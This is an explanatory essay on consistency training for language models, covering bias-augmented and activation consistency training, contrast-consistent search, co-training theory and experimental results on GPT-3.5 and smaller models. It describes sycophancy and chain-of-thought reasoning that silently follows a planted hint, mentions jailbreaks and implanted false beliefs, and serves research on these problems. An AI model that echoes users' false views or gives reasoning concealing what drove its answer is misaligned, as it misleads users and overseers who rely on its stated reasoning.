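# Consistency training and divided belief in language models

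## What consistency training is and what would count as unifying a model's beliefs

Consistency training is a family of methods for making a language model's answers agree with one another. The methods reward the model for producing matching outputs or internal states on related inputs, and they don't need correct answers as labels. They address a common fault in which a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when the question is reworded, translated or given with a hint.

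Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, give an example from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When asked a multiple-choice question about oil spills without a hint, the model reasoned that a spill usually reduces available nutrients and correctly chose A. When the prompt contained a hint for B, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on net, and it chose B. Its written reasoning did not mention the hint. Such a hint can be a user saying which answer they favour. A model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view, even a false one, is called sycophancy.

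GPT-3.5 could evidently work out the right answer under one prompt but not the other. If its developers trained it to give the same answer under both, would that unify what the model knows, or only make its outputs agree? Could the same training make a model consistently wrong?

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities are its output distribution. To compute them, the model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. Training adjusts the model's internal settings in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

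### Divided belief, in people and in models

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs would behave. Asked to point north, he points at right angles to the road when he is on the street, and along the track when he is on the train. He acts on a different sensible picture in each place, rather than on a single picture of an impossible Princeton. Egan therefore gives up the assumption that a single body of belief guides everything a person does. He borrows Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas, where the map the person uses depends on the situation.

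Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make the idea more precise with an "access table", in which each row pairs a kind of question with the information a person can immediately use to answer it. When their character Jack is asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies immediately that she is the person in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he is stumped. The table doesn't describe how Jack's memory stores the fact. Similar caution is wise with language models. If a model's answers differ between two prompts, it may hold two separate bodies of knowledge, or a single body that only one of the prompts reaches, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

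Language models have a problem much like Jack's. Models that have learned "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) lists this among several similar failures. It also cites work in which leading models recited facts inside a Wikipedia-like passage but failed to give the same facts when asked questions about them. In other work it cites, leading models answering without extended reasoning failed to recall facts in other languages when Wikipedia had them in only one.

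Positing a new fragment for every prompt would make the divided picture fit any answers a model gives, but would explain nothing. Egan sees this danger, as do Elga and Rayo, and all three want divisions coarse enough to be explanatory. Saying that a model has a fact in English but not in Swahili would qualify, because it predicts answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

The older examples may not show how divided the best current models are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested the opposite hypothesis, that a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, predicts what a model will say and decide about that case. The study put 16 prompts to each model on 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. It inferred the number from some responses and used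 it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models scored much lower, which is a good reason not to treat GPT-3.5 as typical of 2026 models. However, the prompts varied the kind of judgement or decision the model had to make. They did not change the language or add a user's mistaken opinion, the conditions under which the failures above occurred.

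The word "belief" itself needs some care here. The thinnest reading is behavioural. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. That leaves out conduct, so *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures both what a model states and which action it chooses when it has tools to call. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model and ask for more. For them an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements:

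- accuracy, on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer;
- coherence, across rephrasings and logical combinations of sentences;
- uniformity, across subject areas;
- use, in the sense that it helps to determine what the model outputs.

To judge a training method, it is enough to define a belief as a stable disposition to give an answer and use it in other tasks. This definition doesn't imply consciousness or conviction. Stability is a matter of degree, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure it for individual statements. Among beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones changed more under repeated challenge in conversation in 83.3% of the combinations of model and domain.

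### The recipe and its history

The trainer first pairs two versions of a question. These may be equivalent questions, which have the same correct answer but differ in wording, format, language or surrounding text, or they may be a clean prompt, which is the question on its own, and a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue that should not change the answer. The trainer then chooses a target answer for the model to match on the other versions. The target usually comes from the model: its response to the clean prompt, a vote among several responses, an average, or whichever response gets the best score. Finally, the trainer fine-tunes the model with a penalty for differing from the target. In the oil-spill case, the trainer saves the model's reasoning for A, puts the hint for B back into the question, and trains the model to write the saved reasoning anyway, without needing to know whether A is correct.

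Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling an answer. The function $f_\theta$ gives what should match in a model with parameters $\theta$, which may be its outputs or its activations. The distance $d$ measures how far apart the two results are, and the formula averages it ($\mathbb{E}$) without using the correct answer.

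The formula treats the two versions alike. Some methods do too, so training can move a right answer towards a wrong one as easily as the reverse. Other methods hold one answer fixed, which protects it but also passes any errors it contains to the other answer.

Before chatbots, researchers used consistency training, under the name consistency regularisation, to learn from unlabelled data. Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, altered an unlabelled example in a way that should keep its meaning, for instance by translating a sentence into another language and back, and trained the model to make the same prediction for both versions. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this to factual knowledge, using a loss that pushed a model towards the same answer on paraphrases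 of one fact. In 2024 Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which fine-tunes a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue added as it did to the same prompt without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, extended BCT to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, and added activation consistency training (ACT), which matches activations instead of text. In 2026 Africa and Mani compared seven methods, including one that keeps the most confident of three responses and one that has the model revise its own draft.

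### What the training might have changed

Suppose the trained model now answers A with or without the hint. The desired result is integration, in which one body of knowledge determines the model's answers to all versions of the question and to questions about what the answer implies. Another possibility is output smoothing, in which the answers agree on inputs like the trained ones while the underlying knowledge stays divided. Or the model may only have learned to ignore one kind of cue, text such as "I think the answer is B", with no change in how it stores or retrieves facts.

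Ignoring a cue is useful, and it may be enough for a developer worried only about sycophancy. BCT barely helped with a bias that comes from the order of the answer options. Chua and colleagues guess that this is because the prompt then contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. BCT also did not make GPT-3.5 more consistent across paraphrases.

Howe and Wingate produced something very close to output smoothing. They trained small models from scratch on text in which every token had between two and eight separate codes, as if the same material came in several languages with no words in common. Some of the training data showed the same passage in two codes, side by side. The models learned to translate between codes almost perfectly, but in most settings the paired passages did not improve their general performance, which stayed poor. This suggests that the models were still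 learning each code as a separate subject. In the smallest model tested this way, the paired passages began to help only at eight codes, or at six under a different training setting.

When the researchers gave matching tokens identical starting values in every code, the disadvantage caused by the division disappeared. The models could therefore have shared what they learned across codes, but ordinary training did not find that solution. None of these experiments fine-tuned a large finished model, and the largest model had about a billion parameters, so we cannot infer from them what BCT does. The results do mean that excellent agreement between two presentations is weak evidence of shared knowledge.

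### Tests, from easy to hard

Distinguishing the outcomes requires transfer tests, which check whether the model's answers agree on wordings, formats, languages or implied facts that the training did not use. The first test below is only the baseline for those tests.

1. Trained wordings. Does the model agree across the kinds of pair it saw in training? Every outcome passes this, and a failure means only that the training did not take.
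2. New wordings. The tester writes fresh paraphrases, or puts the hint in a form the training left out. A model that has merely learned to skip one sort of hint gains nothing on paraphrases. Smoothed outputs may well pass if the new wordings resemble the old.
3. New formats or languages. After training on English multiple choice, the tester asks open questions, or asks in Swahili. The less the surface has in common with the training data, the harder it is to explain agreement by resemblance.
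4. Implied facts. The question depends on the fact without stating it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built good examples in their work on implanting false facts. Having trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety protocols in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance.
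5. Spread of a newly taught fact. Once consistency training is over, the tester teaches the model something new in one language or format only and looks for it in the others. Shared knowledge should show the change everywhere. Separate copies that training had brought into line should not, because nothing has yet aligned them on this fact.
6. Internal measurements. Researchers compare activations across versions, or fit a probe, a small separate model that reads the activations and guesses whether the language model treats a statement as true.

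The order of these levels is rough, and a model that passes a test at one level can still have divided beliefs at another. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when they asked it to critique a text containing it. This is similar to Lewis's example of relying on different beliefs about direction on Nassau Street and on the train.

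Internal measurements come last because they are the hardest to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that scored over 80% on a set of common facts but fell to 40–60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth only in the original data. When a method like ACT trains activations to match, finding that they match on similar prompts only repeats the first test on the model's activations.

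None of the six tests measures whether a belief is true. A model with one well-integrated false belief would pass them all, and the cake model is partly like this. Training for consistency alone can also produce a cruder kind of consistent error. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to answer yes-or-no questions about medical images using only a consistency loss. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image, so its answers to paraphrases agreed almost perfectly while its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a second loss term that rewards correct answers fixed this, but it requires having those answers. Taking the target from the clean prompt makes this collapse less likely, since the targets differ from question to question. However, where the model's clean answer is wrong,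 the training teaches it to give the wrong answer under the wrapped prompt too.

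## What agreement between answers can and cannot guarantee

The general consistency loss does not use correct answers, so any gain in accuracy must come from how the trainer fills in the formula or from information the model already contained.

### The choices inside the loss

To turn the formula into a training method, the trainer has to choose which versions to compare, which quantity must match, how to measure the distance, and which side to update.

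Pairing two versions of a prompt assumes that the difference between them shouldn't affect the answer. This is usually safe for paraphrases but less safe for hints, because users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four consistency methods and found that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is expected, because the formula penalises any change of answer that follows a cue, even when the new answer is better.

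Consistency training can match the text of responses, as in BCT, or activations, as in ACT. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two more options. One matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The other matches activations inside each layer's MLP, the part that processes every token separately. It uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors but not their magnitudes, so two different activations can have zero cosine distance. The choice of what to match affects results. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy equally well, but that BCT reduced jailbreaks more.

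To control which side moves, trainers use a stop-gradient. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. A stop-gradient makes the training software treat one side of the comparison as a constant. For ACT, as Africa and Mani describe it, the loss is in outline

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell,t}\big\|h^{\text{wrapped}}_{\ell,t} - \mathrm{sg}\big(h^{\text{clean}}_{\ell,t}\big)\big\|_2\Big]$$

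where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the side that stays fixed. BCT gets the same effect by saving the clean response as text before training starts.

Suppose a model gives the true answer with probability 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.3 when the prompt contains a misleading hint. If the loss is the squared difference and both probabilities can move freely, they move by equal amounts and meet at 0.6. With a stop-gradient on the clean side, the 0.3 rises to 0.9. But if the hint is correct and raises the probability of the true answer from 0.2 to 0.7, the same stop-gradient lowers it back to 0.2. The stop-gradient also doesn't fully protect the clean answer, because both prompts run through the same parameters and an update aimed at one answer can shift the other.

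*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its stated rules predict its behaviour. If a stated rule implies that the model will refuse a request but it complies, training can either make it refuse or relax the rule until it predicts compliance. Both outcomes score well under the loss, but a developer worried about harmful requests would want only the refusal.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Take a set of questions with one correct answer each, and put every question to the model in two versions. Let $c$ be the share of questions on which the two answers agree. Where they agree, both may be right. Where they differ, at most one is right. The best case is that every agreement is correct and every disagreement includes one correct answer, so

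$$\text{mean accuracy} \le c + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

A model that agrees with itself on 70% of questions ($c = 0.7$) therefore cannot average more than 85% accuracy, and a developer can calculate this limit without an answer key. Disagreement proves that some answers are wrong, but even full agreement does not prove that any are right, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of every question has $c = 1$ and an accuracy of zero. Training that raises $c$ from 0.7 to 1 raises the maximum possible accuracy to 100% but does not guarantee any minimum.

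Now suppose the accuracies on the two versions are $a$ and $b$. The model is wrong on a share $1-a$ of questions in one version and $1-b$ in the other. Even if these errors never fall on the same question, they touch at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$ of the questions. On all the others both answers are right, and so they agree:

$$\text{agreement} \ge 1-(1-a)-(1-b) = a+b-1$$

Accuracies of 95% and 90% guarantee agreement on at least 85% of questions. High accuracy forces agreement, but agreement does not force accuracy.

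The same calculation shows when consistency training improves accuracy. Let $u$ be the share of questions on which exactly one version gets the right answer. Suppose training makes both versions right on a fraction $s$ of these questions and both wrong on the rest, and leaves answers to all other questions unchanged. Mean accuracy then changes by $(s-\tfrac12)u$. With $u = 0.3$, a target answer that is right on 90% of the disputed questions raises accuracy by 12 points, and one that is right on 40% lowers it by 3 points. BCT with misleading hints should do well by this measure, because a model is usually more accurate without the hint. There is no such reason to expect $s$ to exceed one half for two arbitrary paraphrases.

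### One model, three wordings

The choice of target can decide the outcome even when the model and the questions stay the same. Suppose a trainer asks a model a question in three wordings, and the question has one true and one false answer. The model gives the true answer with probability 0.9 in wording A and 0.4 in wordings B and C, so it favours the truth in only one of the three. Now suppose training makes the model's answer probabilities match the target in every wording.

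| How the trainer sets the target | Probability of the truth in all three wordings | Answer the model now favours |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three probabilities | 0.57 | True |
| Majority vote, one vote per wording | 0 | False |
| Anchor on wording A | 0.9 | True |
| Anchor on wording B or C | 0.4 | False |

In every row, the answers end in perfect agreement. Averaging favours the truth because the model's confidence in it under wording A outweighs its mild preference for the falsehood under the other two wordings. The vote ignores confidence, so those two wordings outvote wording A and the model learns the falsehood under all three. Anchoring teaches the model to give the chosen wording's answer under every wording, whether that answer is true or false.

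The outcome also depends on how the trainer chooses the majority answer. If the trainer draws one random answer from each wording and takes the majority of those, instead of the majority of favoured answers, the result is true about 59% of the time. Averaging helps only some users. Someone who always takes the model's most likely answer gets the truth on one wording in three before averaging and on all three after, while someone whose software samples answers at random averages 57% both before and after.

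The distance function also determines what kind of average the three wordings settle on. Squared differences between probabilities give the ordinary mean, 0.57. Squared differences between log-odds, which give more weight to near-certainty, produce 0.61. With starting probabilities of 0.99, 0.3 and 0.15, the ordinary mean is 0.48, which favours the falsehood, but the log-odds version is 0.66, which favours the truth. When the target is chosen by score, the result depends on whether higher-scoring responses tend to be better, which Africa and Mani state as a formal proposition.

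### When agreement is evidence of truth

People are often right to treat agreement as evidence. Two witnesses who have never met and describe the same car are more convincing than one. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, worked out what this intuition requires in machine learning.

Blum and Mitchell's example was a program that recognises the home pages of university courses. The program has two views of each page: the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. They assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page correctly, given enough labelled examples. They also assumed conditional independence, which means that among pages of the same type, the words on the page carry no information about the words in the links. Under these assumptions, they proved that a program can learn to classify accurately from unlabelled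 pages alone if it starts with a rule slightly better than chance and if its type of classifier can be learned from randomly mislabelled examples.

The paper's example of a weak rule, the appearance of the word "handouts", shows how the proof works. Suppose that of 100 pages, 20 are course pages, 10 contain "handouts", and 5 of those 10 are course pages. The word is a poor label because it marks only 5 of the 20 course pages and wrongly marks 5 of the other 80. Still, it marks 25% of course pages and only about 6% of the rest. Independence ensures that its mistakes are random with respect to the link words. A second classifier that uses only the links can therefore average out the mistakes and learn which link words are associated with course pages. If the mistakes followed a pattern in the links, that classifier would learn the mistakes too.

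Blum and Mitchell tried the idea on 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, starting with only 12 labelled pages. Two classifiers, one for each view, took turns labelling the pages they were most confident about and adding them to a shared training set. The combined classifier's error rate fell from 11.1% to 5.0%, averaged over five splits of the data. The classifier that used the page text halved its error rate, while the one that used the links barely improved, from 12.4% to 11.6%. Blum and Mitchell acknowledge that they tested only one dataset and one category.

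According to a footnote in their paper, even under perfect independence, four pairs of classifiers always agree across the two views: the correct pair, its exact opposite, the pair that always answers yes, and the pair that always answers no. Agreement rules out every other pair but cannot distinguish between these four. The slight initial lean towards the truth selects the correct one. The medical image model that learned to say "Yes" to every question had ended up with the third pair.

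### Why rewordings share errors

Agreement between two sources is informative when their errors are independent. Suppose each source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on everything and are still right only 80% of the time.

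Asking one model the same question in two wordings is close to the second case. The same parameters produce both answers, so if the training data contained a common misconception, both answers can repeat it. Close paraphrases are near the "unhelpful" extreme that Blum and Mitchell describe, in which the two views are identical and agreement may carry no useful information.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a standard formula for how much correlation costs. If $N$ answers have an average error correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, they are worth

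$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Eight attempts at a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6. More attempts hardly help, because the value can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 3.3 votes in this case. The study tried to lower the correlation by telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, and this did not work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had more success. There, 12 prompts that each checked a different aspect of a proof produced less correlated votes than one prompt repeated 12 times. A likely reason for the difference is that the proof checks were really different questions, each with its own ways to go wrong, while the varied strategies were all attempts at the same one. That is encouraging for methods that compare an answer with its implications, and less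 so for methods that only reword.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) distinguishes errors that vary from sample to sample from "self-consistent" errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time. As models grew larger, the varying errors became much rarer, but the self-consistent ones stayed as common or became more common. Comparing a larger model's answers with each other would therefore miss a greater share of its mistakes.

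Asking several different models is a natural remedy, and *Too Consistent to Detect* found that self-consistent errors often differ between models. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Multiple choice exaggerates the overlap somewhat, since there are only a few wrong options. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging other models' responses, found that judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as judges from the same company. No measure of agreement can detect the cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer, which *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the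 "shared-error floor".

### Searching for truth by its logic

Agreement between paraphrases is a weak constraint because almost any belief can satisfy it. A stricter kind of consistency, such as never judging both a statement and its negation to be true, might single out what a model really knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

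CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe on its activations. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$). It records the model's activations for both, and subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe turns each activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. For each question, training minimises

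$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The left-hand term makes the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term, so the right-hand term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards particular options. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. This suggested that the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so for their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever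 direction scored better.

Their argument assumes that few other features of a model have the same logical structure as truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss does not support this assumption. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h$ for the "No" text. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, as it would be for a perfect truth detector. The paper also proved that any probe can be converted into one for an arbitrary property without changing a corrected version of the loss.

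These theorems show that such probes would be optimal, but not whether training finds them, and a linear probe on real activations can't compute every property. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, and many of its runs separated the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead contained the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion of the film. In a subtler version, Alice always misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the CCS runs matched her answers about companies while classifying everything else well.

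The case of Alice is more worrying because it suggests that adding logical constraints may not help. Representing what various people believe should help a model predict human writing, and a person's beliefs can be as coherent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and concede that the probes may have tracked something simpler than Alice's opinion, such as whether two words in the prompt matched.

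Researchers have since tried to fix the approach. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, which should remove a distraction like "Banana" if it forms its own group. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports much stronger results with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Fine-tuning on these labels matched or exceeded human supervision, and the study also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

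Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory that makes this result compatible with that of Farquhar and colleagues. On their account, the supervision in such methods comes from pretraining, the model's original training on large amounts of text. Searching for coherent answers works when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generates correct answers, but it isn't guaranteed to work otherwise. Pretraining plays much the same role as the weak starting rule in co-training.

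One would then expect failures wherever something other than truth is more salient to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found such failures in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. On a set of real political statements with no planted words, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from easier tasks, helped only partly. The study used Llama 3.1 models without written reasoning and a less compute-intensive relative of ICM, so newer systems may do better.

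### Same answers by separate routes

Matching answers reveal little about how the model produces them. Suppose a model answers English questions from one store of facts, A, and Swahili questions from another, B. The consistency loss for a question $x$ is then $d(f_A(x), f_B(x))$, which is zero whenever the two stores give the same output. It is also zero if a single store serves both languages. Once the outputs match on the training questions, the gradient vanishes and the loss does nothing more to merge the stores. Telling one store from two would take a transfer test, such as teaching the model a new fact in one language and checking whether it spreads to the other.

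Training may tend towards the shared solution anyway, because one store takes up less of the model's capacity than two. But this is an empirical question, and Howe and Wingate's results are a reason not to assume it does. Their small models could have shared what they learned across codes but didn't.

Matching activations constrains a model more than matching outputs does. If two prompts put the model in the same state at a given point, it continues the same way from there. But the constraint applies only to the prompts used in training. The loss also doesn't constrain the activations for the words of an added hint, because those words have no counterpart in the clean prompt, and these activations can still affect later tokens. Researchers have to measure how closely the activations match in practice.

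In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the effect of a trained fix depended on the form of the prompt. The misleading cue came before the answer options in their training data. All four methods usually greatly reduced the influence of cues in that position, but had much less effect on the same kind of cue placed after the options. A model that had learned to answer from the question alone should resist the cue in either place. Position mattered least for a Llama model trained to give each answer as often with the cue as without it, rather than to match particular text or activations.

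## Experiments with misleading cues in the prompt

Misleading hints are well suited to consistency training because a trainer can produce thousands of prompt pairs by adding hints to existing multiple-choice questions, and the model's answer without the hint is usually the better one. This advantage shrinks when the model is already sycophantic, and Africa and Mani found that consistency training could make matters worse in that case.

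### How BCT works

Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5 in four steps.

1. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions with no hint and saved 10,000 of its responses. Half contained written reasoning and half gave only an answer.
2. For each question they picked one option at random and added a sentence in which the user suggests that option. GPT-4 wrote 64 wordings of the suggestion, and its place in the prompt varied.
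3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to produce the saved response when the prompt contained the hint.
4. To preserve its general abilities, they mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses to them.

The suggested option is random, so the hint is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and its answers would still depend on the hint.

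For a single question, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\theta_0$ marks the original model, which generated $y$. The loss falls as the saved response becomes more probable under the wrapped prompt. The loss covers every token of the response, so it trains the model to reproduce the reasoning as well as the final letter.

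Fine-tuning a model on its own responses may change its behaviour even without hints in the prompts. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of GPT-3.5 as a control, using the same amount of text but pairing clean prompts with clean responses. Any advantage of BCT over this self-training control must come from the hints.

The main measure in these experiments is the biased reasoning rate, which is how often the model picks a particular wrong option when a cue points to it, minus how often it picks that option without the cue. If a model chooses wrong option B on 35% of questions with a cue for B and on 12% without one, the rate is 23 percentage points. The subtraction matters because a model that is bad at a subject will often pick the cued option by chance.

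### What it did to GPT-3.5

The test questions came from datasets not used in training, and all but one of the cues in the table below were also new to the model. The figures are biased reasoning rates in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, they measure how often the answer changed.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
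| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer planted in its earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly labelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares mark right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Bets in the examples turn out as expected, then one does not | 34 | 33 | 25 |
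| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced bias from the trained cue by 86% and from the other eight cues by an average of 37%. The effect sizes are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern still matters because later work builds on the same method.

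The training transferred unevenly to other cues. Training against a user's suggestion also made the model less likely to follow the black squares, which contain no opinion. That is hard to explain if the model had only learned to ignore sentences like "I think the answer is B". But the training barely helped against an argument for a wrong option. Chua and colleagues suggest this may be because the argument gets the model to copy faulty reasoning steps. The order of the options made as much difference as before. Transfer was also weaker when training used a single wording of the hint instead of 64, with an average reduction of only 20% on untrained cues.

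BCT also reduced biased reasoning that was coherent, meaning that it had no obvious logical error and supported the final answer. Human reviewers find this kind of error hard to catch. The researchers read 971 of the models' chains of thought on a broad exam of academic subjects and found such reasoning in 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses before BCT and 15.1% after. A reviewer who did not know the subject might well have approved it, but BCT does not require anyone to judge whether the reasoning is correct.

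Accuracy on ordinary questions with clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% before training to 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% in the control. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, so the model had become somewhat worse at using what the user wrote even when the task called for it.

### The paraphrase test

If BCT had made GPT-3.5 answer from a single body of knowledge, its answers should also have become more consistent when only the wording of a question changed. To test this, Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each of 600 questions, and checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. GPT-3.5 then reasoned through each rewording, always choosing its most probable next token so that random sampling could not cause disagreement.

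They measured disagreement by entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of a question's ten answers that went to option $k$, then

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero bits, an eight–two split has 0.72, and an even split between two options has 1. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after BCT. The self-training control also averaged 1.10, so the hints probably didn't cause the slight rise. GPT-4 averaged 0.76 on the same test, so GPT-3.5 had clear room to improve.

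The training removed most of the effect of a user's suggestion but left the model's answers as scattered across rewordings as the control's. This is strong evidence against integration. If the model had learned to use one store of knowledge whatever the surrounding text, its answers should also have become more consistent across rewordings. Improvement on the hints alone is what we would expect if it had only learned to discount stray cues.

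But entropy can reflect ignorance as well as divided knowledge. When a model has almost no idea of the answer, a trivial change of wording can change its choice, even if its knowledge is not divided. GPT-3.5 got more than a third of the clean questions wrong, so some of its 1.01 bits must reflect ignorance, which BCT could not have removed. Still, GPT-3.5 surely knew some of these answers under one wording and missed them under another, and BCT did not reduce the total at all. The model never trained on paraphrases, so the test shows that consistency under hints did not spread to them, not that consistency training cannot help with them.

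### How much of the gain comes from the hints

In Chua and colleagues' experiment, the self-trained control was also less biased than the original model. On the trained cue, self-training accounted for 7 of BCT's 20 points of improvement. Gupta and colleagues repeated this comparison on two small open models, which answered with a letter and no written reasoning. On Gemma (2 billion parameters), self-training alone reduced the model's tendency to follow the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did. On Llama (8 billion), it increased the model's tendency to follow cues. Without this control, a fall in sycophancy after BCT is therefore weak evidence about what the hinted pairs taught the model.

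BCT also transferred less well in these experiments. On Llama, it hardly changed how often the model followed five types of cue it had not been trained on. This makes the 37% reduction look less like a general property of BCT. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, though, because Gupta and colleagues used models much smaller than GPT-3.5 is thought to be, had them answer without reasoning first, and put every training hint at the start of the prompt.

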